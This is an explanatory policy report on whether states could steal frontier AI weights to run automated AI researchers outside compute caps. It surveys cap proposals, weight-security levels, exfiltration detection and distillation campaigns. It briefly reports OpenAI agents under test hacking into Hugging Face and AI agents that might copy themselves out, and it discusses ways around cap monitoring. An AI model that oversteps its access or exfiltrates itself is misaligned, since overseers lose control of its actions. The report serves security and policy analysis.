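# Stolen frontier AI weights in state data centers as a way around compute caps

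## Weights, inference and what a compute cap would limit

A compute cap legally limits how much computing power AI developers may use, or what they may use it for. Several research groups proposed such caps in 2025 and 2026, mainly to slow AI systems that help build their own successors. One type, the inference cap, limits how much computing power may be used to run AI models, especially as AI researchers. A government could try to escape it by stealing the file that makes up a leading model and running many copies in its own data centers. The law or international agreement that imposes the cap, including its inspections, would not cover those copies.

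No binding cap is in force as of early December 2026. In July over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help build the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". IFP, a Washington think tank, examined the request in August. The Associated Press reported that six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors in September. Members of Congress have put forward three bills on the most advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) singles out a draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would let a federal agency limit how fast a developer's models improve or what goes into them. President Trump opposes any binding rule, and Wiblin (2026, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*) thinks it would be hard to find the 67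 senators and 290 representatives needed to override a veto.

### Weights, training and inference

A large AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A leading model has hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the race towards superhuman AI. During training, a program runs the model on vast amounts of text and other data and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the output.

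Inference means running a trained model. The chips load the weights, take in a question or task, and compute the answer piece by piece. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can do this without the developer's help or paying to train the model. The developer still has its copy of the weights after a theft, so the theft may go unnoticed.

Training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) takes far more computing power than running a copy of it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that a developer with enough chips to train such a model can then use them to run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. It estimates that the number would be many millions within a few years.

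An automated AI researcher is one of these running copies, equipped with tools. It reads papers, writes code, starts experiments and looks at the results, and every step requires inference. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes how development work is increasingly delegated to AI systems. The end point would be a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human involvement, which Anthropic calls recursive self-improvement and says it has not reached. A laboratory that wants twice as many automated researchers needs twice the computing power for inference, but does not need to recruit anyone.

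The number of copies can overstate how much work they do, though. The first systems able to do a researcher's whole job may have to run for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, Forethought calculates that ten million copies would do only about as much work as a few thousand human experts. Inference would then be scarcer and a cap on it more restrictive, at least until copies need less compute to do the same work.

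Research also uses computing power for experiments, since most ideas for improving a model need a test, often a small training run. Some caps cover only running the AI models that do the research, and others cover their experiments too.

### The software intelligence explosion

In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI systems improve AI software, without additional hardware. "Software" here means the structure of the model, the training method, the data, and the programs that let a model use tools or work with other copies of itself.

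If AIs doing AI research find a way to run each copy on half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many of them to look for the next improvement. But the easy discoveries come first, so each new one takes more work. Forethought compares these two effects in a toy model that starts with a single AI writing one research paper a month, where two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months there are two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish in a month and a half and progress speeds up. If it takes six, they need three months and progress slows. In general, progress speeds up when each doubling takes less than twice the research of the one before, and slows when it takes more.

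It is unclear which side of the line AI software falls on. According to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models improved on certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as in earlier years, and estimated that AI's growing role in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration. IFP noted in August that independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no speedup yet.

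If the loop can run on software alone, a cap on hardware might not stop it. A moratorium on new data centers, for example, would leave developers with the chips they already own, and each software improvement could let those chips run more or better AI researchers. Limits defined by computing power also become less restrictive as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls threefold each year. Some single inventions have brought larger reductions, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which cut the requirement about sevenfold. Human researchers produced almost all of these gains.

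Fixed hardware would still limit how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of models could take months. Forethought expects both constraints to slow progress but sees plausible ways around them, such as algorithms that let experiments and training runs use less compute. So a regime meant to prevent a software intelligence explosion has to control what the chips are used for as well as how many there are.

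### What the proposals would limit

The MIRI researchers' draft treaty mainly limits training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations that chips perform. States would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, which is slightly less than developers used to train some near-frontier models of 2025, and any further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would need advance approval and would train under inspection. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone could train freely.

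To enforce a compute cap, inspectors have to know where the chips are. Because chips differ in speed, the draft treaty counts them in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. One H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would have to place every cluster above 16 H100e in a declared facility and register it, then update the register at least every 90 days.

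Smaller holdings could stay where they are, unmonitored, as long as nobody networks them into a larger cluster. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the exemption covers nearly all hobbyists and many small firms. Scher and colleagues chose the number with training in mind. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24.

The draft has no cap on inference and lets states keep using existing AI systems in the monitored facilities. It would deal with automated AI research through a separate ban on research that advances the frontier. The draft acknowledges that controls on inference "would require more invasive measures" and that inspectors can tell much more easily whether a data center is training a new model than whether an existing model is doing forbidden research. Its assessment in August 2025 was that existing models were too weak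 for this to matter much. The METR finding makes that harder to assume, and a state could use a stolen frontier model without a prohibited training run.

In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Calero argues that a cap on training runs would leave most of the work that produces better algorithms untouched, because the final training run uses only about 10% of a company's research and development computing. That figure rests on one estimate for one laboratory in one year. Calero would instead set a hard cap on the total computing power each company may use for research in a year, add a progressive tax below the cap, and keep a limit on single training runs as a backstop. The total would include failed runs, experiments, synthetic data, model copies run as researchers, and purchased access to models whose output helps the research.

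A dishonest company could book research as ordinary inference, because chips do much the same arithmetic whether a copy of the model is answering a customer or designing the next model. Calero concedes this weakness, and it is one reason for the backstop, since a large training run is harder to disguise.

The most detailed proposals for limiting automated research are in *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It sets out four options for US companies. The simplest would require them to use 100% of their computing power on inference for outside customers, which amounts to a pause. The second would require, for example, 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results the company publishes. The remaining 5% would be for improving capabilities and would have to cover training, experiments and running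 AI researchers.

The wording can confuse, because the rule sets a minimum for one kind of inference and thereby a maximum for another. It is an inference cap in the sense that matters for automated research. Take a company with one million H100e, a round number for illustration. Under the 70/25 split it could put 50,000 H100e into capabilities work. A state that ran the same model on 100,000 H100e outside the regime would have twice as much computing power for that purpose, with a tenth of the company's chips. (The comparison is somewhat generous to the state, since the AI Futures Project assumes that published safety research would speed up capabilities about as much as another 5% would.)

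AI Futures Project would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' records, so that they couldn't outsource the research and buy back the results. Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check how companies use their computing power. Even a complete pause would allow a little progress, because companies could stockpile training data beforehand and human engineers would keep making inference more efficient.

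The third option, an alternative to the second, limits which model does the research. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors would have to judge whether a given piece of AI activity counts as AI research, which the group thinks feasible with some practice. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a much weaker version, a 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps to improve future ones. A state that stole the newest weights would gain most directly from breaking this kind of rule, because it could do research with the newest model while the developer's own researchers had to use one at least nine months old.

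The last option caps risk instead of quantities, with a limit such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as estimated by outside assessors. The AI Futures Project considers it the best regime if done well. It also needs the most preparation, and it depends on judgments that companies and governments would have strong reasons to try to influence.

### Two routes around a cap

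There are two main ways to run AI researchers outside these rules. In the state route, a government steals frontier weights and runs them on large clusters that the compute-cap regime does not control. In the diffuse route, many hobbyists, firms or criminals each run a leaked model, or an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has published), on a small amount of hardware.

The MIRI draft leaves room for the diffuse route almost by design. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using models whose weights are already public, and try only to prevent large changes to those models. The exemption for 16 H100e would also allow more over time unless the research ban held. If the historical trend continued, inspectors would have to monitor clusters as small as about 5 H100e after one year and about 2 after two years to keep the same assurance about training.

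A state can run stolen weights in its own data centers openly or in secret. The AI Futures Project wrote its August options for a purely domestic American cap. Such a cap would bind no foreign government, so another state could steal American weights and run them without limit without breaching it. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US developers halted, which gives some idea of how long a cap could last if only the US adopted it.

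A state can openly refuse to join an international agreement, leaving the other parties to decide how hard to press it. The MIRI draft would deny non-parties AI chips and chip-making equipment by default and allow sanctions or, at the extreme, action to disrupt their projects. A state that refuses can therefore build in plain view but may struggle to buy hardware. A signatory that cheats may buy chips under supervision, with approval presumed, but has to hide either some of the chips or what they are doing. AI Futures Project calls unmonitored computing power outside an agreement "dark compute" and wants governments to limit it before any agreement begins. A cheating signatory might also use declared chips and pass off research as permitted inference. Inspections are meant to catch this kind of cheating and do little about a government that has announced it will not comply.

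Both kinds of defection become more attractive the longer a cap holds, because chips and algorithms keep improving and the gap widens between what developers are allowed to build and what they could build. Calero calls this gap an overhang and argues that as it grows, exceeding the cap gets cheaper, so more actors can do it, and whoever does so gains more.

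## How weights could be stolen and how well they are protected

How hard it is for a government to steal the weights depends on how much effort it makes and how well the developer guards them. Most discussion of both uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organization RAND (2024), which sorts attackers into five classes and sets out five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each class has all the abilities of the ones below it. A developer is at a given level if it can probably stop attackers of the matching class.

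| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the protections RAND expects |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including many hobbyist hackers | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, an insider-threat program, two independent layers of security |
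| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, protection of weights while chips use them, four layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

The classes describe operations, so one country can appear in two of them. The leading cyber powers can each run more than a hundred SL4-class operations a year, but only a handful of SL5-class ones. A state that wanted a frontier model to escape a compute cap would very probably make the theft one of its few SL5-class operations, so SL5 is the relevant security level.

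The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from the leading laboratories, has described what such an operation might look like. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) assumes the equivalent of 1,000 experts whose knowledge is years ahead of what is public. They work for years with up to $1 billion and use access their state has built up over decades. The main case for SL5 is a laboratory close to fully automating AI research, which is also the situation in which governments would be most likely to impose a cap. A major power can afford to spend $1 billion. The US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and RAND cites estimates of $400 million to $800 million a year for North Korea. States can also reuse tools from earlier operations, so the extra cost of one more target may be much lower.

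### The ways in

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four categories, with 15 vectors in total, cover ordinary computer intrusion: running code on the company's machines, taking over accounts, defeating the system that controls access, and finding a copy or an entrance that the main defenses do not cover. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as exploiting flaws in machine-learning software. It also includes distillation, which copies a model's abilities from its outputs without accessing the weights. A sixth covers wiretaps, leaked signals and getting into networks with no internet connection.

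The other three categories depend less on hacking. Seven vectors involve physical access, from a planted device to a military takeover of the site. Three go through the supply chain, which includes the equipment, code and outside vendors a company relies on. Five rely on people, for example through bribery, extortion or getting an agent hired. Attackers have used the vast majority of the 38 vectors against real targets of some kind.

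RAND judged eight of the vectors likely infeasible for criminals, insiders and less capable attackers, but feasible for leading state institutions. State attackers may know of many software flaws that the software's makers have not yet found, which is one reason SL4 calls for four independent layers of security. Only a state or an army could attempt a military takeover. For the other 30 vectors, a state's main advantage is that it has more people, money and patience than other attackers.

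The feasibility scores came from consultations with 32 experts. They estimate the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company at SL1, so they overstate the danger to a well-defended laboratory, though repeated attempts would raise the odds of success. The experts largely agreed about weaker attackers but much less about states. Some thought SL3 was enough against anyone, while others thought no defense could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

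RAND mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign government working in secret. A developer has much less protection against its own government, which can use the law, its intelligence services or soldiers. An agreement between states would also have to account for this, since a signatory with a leading developer on its territory might not need to steal weights from abroad.

### The size of the file

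Frontier weights take up terabytes, which makes them harder to copy out secretly than a password or a design document. Defenders also benefit, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), because an inference server does predictable work, mostly matrix multiplication, and mostly sends out text. But the model has to serve an enormous number of customer requests every day, so some route between the weights and the outside world has to stay open.

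A developer can narrow that route by limiting how much data a server may send out. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) describes strict upload limits, set at the minimum that legitimate users need, as among the simplest and most effective defenses. A model with one trillion weights, which is within the range Scher and colleagues give for leading models, takes up two terabytes if the developer stores each weight in two bytes. Without a limit, a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could carry that file out in about 27 minutes.

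The limit could allow only the text that the model writes. At the low end of Forethought's estimate, 100,000 copies writing ten words a second each would produce roughly six million bytes a second.

2 × 10^12 bytes ÷ 6 × 10^6 bytes per second ≈ 333,000 seconds, or just under four days

A thief who used the whole allowance would need four days, but that would leave no room for customers' answers, and somebody would notice. A thief who could hide in 1% of the traffic would need almost 13 months. If the developer compressed the text before it left, it could set a lower limit, and both thefts would take longer.

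How much a slow leak would weaken a cap depends on the type of cap. Under the proposed nine-month wait, if the weights took 13 months to arrive, the state would get a model that the developer's own researchers could already use, though it would still escape any limit on the number of copies. During a long pause, the newest model stays the newest, so a year's delay would matter much less to the state.

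Slow leaks are also the hardest to spot. A compromised server could hide small pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. The developer can run the same request on a server it trusts and compare the results, but even uncompromised servers give slightly different results because of rounding in the arithmetic. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) deals with this by adding up weak evidence over many answers.

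Their method keeps a running score, called an e-process, that does not tend to grow while a server is honest. If the developer raises an alarm when the score reaches 100, an honest server has at most a 1% chance of triggering it, however long the monitoring lasts. This guarantee holds only if mismatches in future traffic resemble those in the trusted traffic used to calibrate the method. In tests on four models against two kinds of attacker, attackers who leaked more were easier to detect.

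None of this helps if the weights leave another way. The 2025 paper on verifying inference does not cover uploads through an employee's laptop or theft of the storage device, and a two-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. RAND's experts argued heatedly over output limits, which some considered extremely useful and almost no burden on legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

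### What thieves have taken so far

The International AI Safety Report, which a panel of independent experts writes for governments, found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but a state that stole weights would have strong reason to keep the theft secret. RAND counted one leak, and arguably two, in which a developer permanently lost control of one of the best models of its time. The models were one from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. Such leaks mostly help the diffuse route, because anyone can download the weights.

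The known thefts from leading laboratories concern trade secrets. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. The material described how Google builds its systems but did not let anyone run a Google model.

*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express in November 2026, describes several other incidents. In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the intruder reached only chat channels open to the whole company. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he was in regular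 contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. The case has not been tried.

Two security firms also got into the systems of leading laboratories in 2026. Hacktron AI said that in July three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. From there they reached some internal systems, including the repository that holds most of the company's code. OpenAI said the repository did not contain the weights. In late October Cathedral Systems said it had broken into Anthropic and gained access to chat channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. An Anthropic spokesperson said the data included business contacts and basic user account records.

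The ideas behind a model need different protection from its weights. A developer can keep weights in a few places and restrict who can access them, but the ideas are scattered through code, documents, messages and people's memories. For this reason RAND has since drawn up a separate set of security levels for what it calls algorithmic insights. A stolen idea may be only a few lines of code, so limits on outgoing data won't stop it from getting out. But a state that has only the ideas still has to train a model, which may break a cap on training.

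The lack of publicly known thefts is stronger evidence that criminals have not stolen frontier weights than that states have not. A criminal group that obtained a frontier model would probably sell it or boast about it. State intruders often stay hidden for years, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

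### How well the laboratories protect their weights

Companies reveal little about their security, partly because details would help attackers. In late 2026 OpenAI said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls and now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that in August the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure. On November 2 OpenAI announced that it would use its own models to test its defenses, together with Cathedral, the firm that had claimed the break-in at Anthropic a few days earlier. It is unclear from these statements which class of attacker OpenAI expects these measures to stop.

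Earlier commitments were also modest. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, reviewed what the companies had promised in 2025. Google DeepMind planned SL2, which does not protect against criminal syndicates or insiders, for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo attributes this to competition, because a company falls behind if it alone spends heavily on security, and to companies bearing only a fraction of the harm from a theft.

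Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, gave the clearest outside estimate of laboratories' security in a May 2025 talk (Thiergart 2025, in *Security*). She thought that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 or getting solidly to SL3, that a few might be starting on SL4, and that some were much further behind. This was her informal judgment, and her project aims to raise these levels. Other specialists broadly share her concern. According to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, the AI data centers now being built are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers.

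Even if the laboratories have gained a full level since Thiergart spoke, they would still be short of SL5. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a description of the task force by its host, the Institute for Security and Technology, predicts that on the current path laboratories will reach automated AI research before they reach SL5. If so, a government might impose a cap while another leading state could steal the best weights with enough effort.

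### What SL5 would take

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that a company could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf products. Nevo wrote a year later that the US would need years to protect its systems to that standard, even if national security suddenly depended on it. Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to be in a position by 2028 or 2029 to adopt SL5 within six months of deciding to. They published the requirements with the longest lead times first, because a company can't quickly add a shielded building or a new kind of chip.

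RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic. It describes a design for SL5 facilities that would run trained models and that, according to RAND, builders could start on today with proven technology. Data would pass through one-way hardware links, and engineers would mathematically verify the critical components. The drawbacks are limited connectivity, fixed software and very restricted physical access. RAND recommends such facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would suit an AI research laboratory poorly because researchers constantly change their software.

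Nevo puts the cost of full-scale SL5 facilities at tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them in partnership with companies, much as the US Department of Energy does with its national laboratories. By comparison, the four biggest American technology companies planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Money is probably a smaller obstacle than time and lost research speed.

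Several things would slow companies down. Under the draft standard, every system that handles the weights directly would sit inside a "weight enclave" in a single building, cut off from outside networks. Only tested and signed code could run there. Transfers above the enclave's outgoing limit would have to be carried by hand on encrypted storage devices, which could make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites. Thiergart thinks the strict separation of information usual in US government programs would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Many of their technical staff are not US citizens, government clearances take too long, and few engineers would agree to move to a remote data center.

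These are expert judgments, and nobody quoted here measured the slowdown, but companies clearly take it seriously. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". A cap that bound all the main American companies would remove some of the reason to choose speed over security, because no rival could use the delay to pull ahead.

### Hardware that holds the weights

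Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to compute with them. Confidential computing is meant to protect them during computation too. The chip decrypts the weights only inside a sealed area that the rest of the machine cannot read, so a thief who copied the encrypted file without the keys could not run the model. The chip also produces a cryptographic proof of which program is running in the sealed area. Irregular, a company that tests AI security, notes that this lets one party check that a program will not copy or leak data before trusting the program with it. Irregular and Anthropic jointly published design principles for inference systems that use this approach, which can protect both the customer's data and the model.

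Current chips fall short of this in ways that matter when the attacker is a state. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor to isolate their memory and verify their code, and that commercial designs are not built to resist physical attacks. Current designs also cannot stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations, each harmless alone, to extract the weights.

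One answer is a 2024 design, so far only a research project, that leaves the separate processor out of the trusted part of the system. Another is to let chips in the enclave run only a fixed set of operations that experts have checked individually and in combination. The second approach needs no cooperation from chipmakers but complicates the developer's engineering. New hardware features take years, so laboratories would have to press chipmakers for them well in advance.

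In 2024, RAND proposed building devices specifically to hold weights and give access to them only through a narrow interface, as banks already do with cryptographic keys. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) has since ranked the field's priorities by importance, with help from more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first, confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security services to laboratories, and the paper discloses that some of its recommendations could expand the firm's market.

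### AI models as burglars and guards

AI models can now do much of the work of a hacker. As recently as May 2025, Thiergart presented the use of OpenAI's o3 model to find an unknown flaw in Linux, the operating system on most servers, as a milestone. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, 2026 testimony from the leading developers' industry body, reports that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a standard test of hacking ability. A version of GPT-5.5 got through a complex simulated network built by the UK AI Security Institute. Stronger models have followed both.

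In Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI, three people using a commercial model reached systems that a leading laboratory wanted to protect. AI also makes stolen material easier to use. The size and complexity of OpenAI's main code repository may have put off some intruders, but an AI agent can now search it for them.

Defenders have the same tools, and a laboratory can also use its newest model to find and fix flaws in its own systems before anyone outside has access to the model. Nevo still expects attackers to benefit first, because they can use a new tool against existing weaknesses at once, while defenders have to evaluate, approve and coordinate a change before they install it on critical systems.

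Nevo's argument seems right for the next few years, though AI will probably help criminals more than leading states. Those states already had skilled staff and stocks of undisclosed software flaws, and even before these models existed, RAND doubted that anyone could keep them out. AI gives weaker groups some of the same abilities, so it might allow more states to attempt the theft. It helps less against guards, locked buildings and isolated networks, the defenses that set SL5 apart from the lower levels.

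A laboratory that automates its research also makes AI agents a new kind of insider. Thiergart and colleagues include AI systems that might copy themselves out among the threats SL5 has to address, but leave specific protections against them for a later version. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Thousands of agents working as AI researchers would need far more access than a customer's chatbot, and a state that manipulated one of them might not need to recruit an employee.

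## What stolen weights add to what a state already has

Stolen weights add only the difference in capability between the stolen model and the best one the state could run anyway. Any government can download the leading open-weight models, and China also has companies that build models close to the frontier. Researchers usually express the difference in months, counting back to when the best American models scored as well as the best Chinese or open-weight models do now.

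### How far Chinese models lag

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models (whose developers keep the weights private) by an average of four months, or eight points on this index. That is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months and seven points.

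Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is one of the strongest open-weight models in Epoch's table. It came out on April 20 and scored 151.6, between two American models from November 2025, GPT-5.1 (149.7) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), so it was about five months behind. The scores are uncertain enough that the error ranges for Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5, which came out three days later, overlap.

The open-weight lag is also a fair guide to China's lag, because most leading Chinese companies publish their best models, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Direct estimates for China tend to be somewhat higher. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an average of about seven months from Epoch, the AI Futures Project estimates four to eight months, and 80,000 Hours estimates six and a half. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s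 AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind.

Some accounts describe a much closer race. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3% in October, the lowest on record. *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Bloomberg Businessweek article published in Spanish by El Financiero, described Moonshot's Kimi K3 as practically equal to Anthropic's most advanced model when it came out in July. A percentage difference in test scores doesn't translate into months, though. Businessweek also had seven models build a website for a fictional coffee shop, and most got everything working. Kimi K3 was cheaper ($11.91, against $48.99 for Anthropic's Fable 5), but the task was too easy to show which model is more capable.

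The gap may also be larger than the usual estimates. The group that runs the WeirdML benchmark compared public and private tests in *How far behind are open models* and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost half. Part of that difference may be because private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which can make the models perform worse. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a spatial reasoning test that uses photos of IKEA furniture.

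Release dates also understate the American lead. Epoch dates a model from its public release, but American developers often use their best models internally for months before that, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The ChinaTalk article therefore adds two months to the American lead. The adjustment matters more for theft than for ordinary comparisons, because a thief inside a developer's network can take an unreleased model.

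A stolen frontier model would probably be seven to nine months ahead of China's best model. A state without its own AI companies would start from roughly the same level as China, because it would use open-weight models, many of them Chinese. But it would have fewer people able to use the stolen model.

### Distillation and the accusations of 2026

A seven-month American lead is small given that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. ChinaTalk reports an IFP estimate that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese companies make up about half of that lead through distillation.

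To distill a model, a developer sends it many questions and trains another model on the answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes four ways a copier can use a stronger model. The stronger model can write practice material, show its step-by-step reasoning for the weaker model to imitate, remove errors from training data, or grade the weaker model's attempts at hard problems. The copier chooses the questions, so it can target particular skills, such as programming. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, but the dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model without permission.

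In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

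Later figures were larger. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of illicitly accessing Claude AI model* (Avcioglu, 2026) describes a June letter to two US senators in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges over about six weeks, or about 640,000 a day, to operators linked to Alibaba. ChinaTalk reports a September figure of 151 million for an Alibaba campaign.

Whether this is a lot depends on how much data a copier needs. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Epoch estimated that DeepSeek used only 6.4 billion tokens to train its R1 model to imitate good answers. An equal share of the exchanges would have given each of the three companies 8 to 21 times that amount, but DeepSeek's actual share was much smaller.

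In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI officially accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling US companies' models (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew, and they say distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. They also allege Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which might help explain how close the two models were.

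The American evidence is hard to check from outside. Anthropic described how it identified the companies, for example by matching account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but did not publish the logs. The agencies' advisory also mistakenly lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 that August and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in late September. Still, Google and OpenAI have reported similar campaigns, and it would be odd for so many companies to keep paying for something that did not help them.

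How much distillation helps is much less certain than whether it happens. CNAS points out that measuring the effect directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models are closest to American ones in programming and science. Those skills are probably the easiest to distill, but a company with few chips would work on them first even without distillation.

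### Distillation compared with theft

A thief gets the whole model, while distillation transfers only the skills that the copier's questions bring out. The result of distillation also depends on how good the copier's starting model was.

A distiller also has to wait until the developer gives customers access. Suppose distillation is worth about six months of progress to China. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new material to distill, and the balance might hardly change. A thief with access to the developer's servers would not have to wait. Rules that delay releases would therefore weaken distillation and make theft more attractive.

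Distillation saves computing power because the American company's chips produce the training material. An advisory from the NSA and other agencies also mentions savings on electricity and basic research, according to The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities*. But the copier still has to train a model, and Anthropic argues that distilling at scale takes advanced chips. A limit on training would therefore be a serious obstacle for the copier. Epoch AI estimates that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, nearly six times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. A state that steals the weights skips training and can use all of its chips to run copies.

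Developers can act against distillation at any time by closing suspicious accounts and hiding their models' reasoning. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists other measures that the agencies recommend, such as altering answers slightly or quietly sending suspected copiers to a weaker model. Anthropic says that, on early evidence, its newest defenses have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, although it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk explains one reason they might. When a model writes code, the customer's own computer carries out most of the steps, so the sequence of actions stays visible even if the reasoning is hidden. A copier can then test which code works and train on that.

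In June, export controls did not cover unauthorized distillation at scale, according to *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* recommends restricting exports to the companies involved, then sanctioning individuals, and finally blocking the companies from the US financial system if they continue.

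Almost all protection for model weights has to come before a theft. A developer that discovers one can fix the vulnerability and protect its next model, but it cannot recover the stolen weights. If measures against distillation work, Chinese companies fall further behind, perhaps towards IFP's figure of 13 months, and a stolen model becomes more valuable to them.

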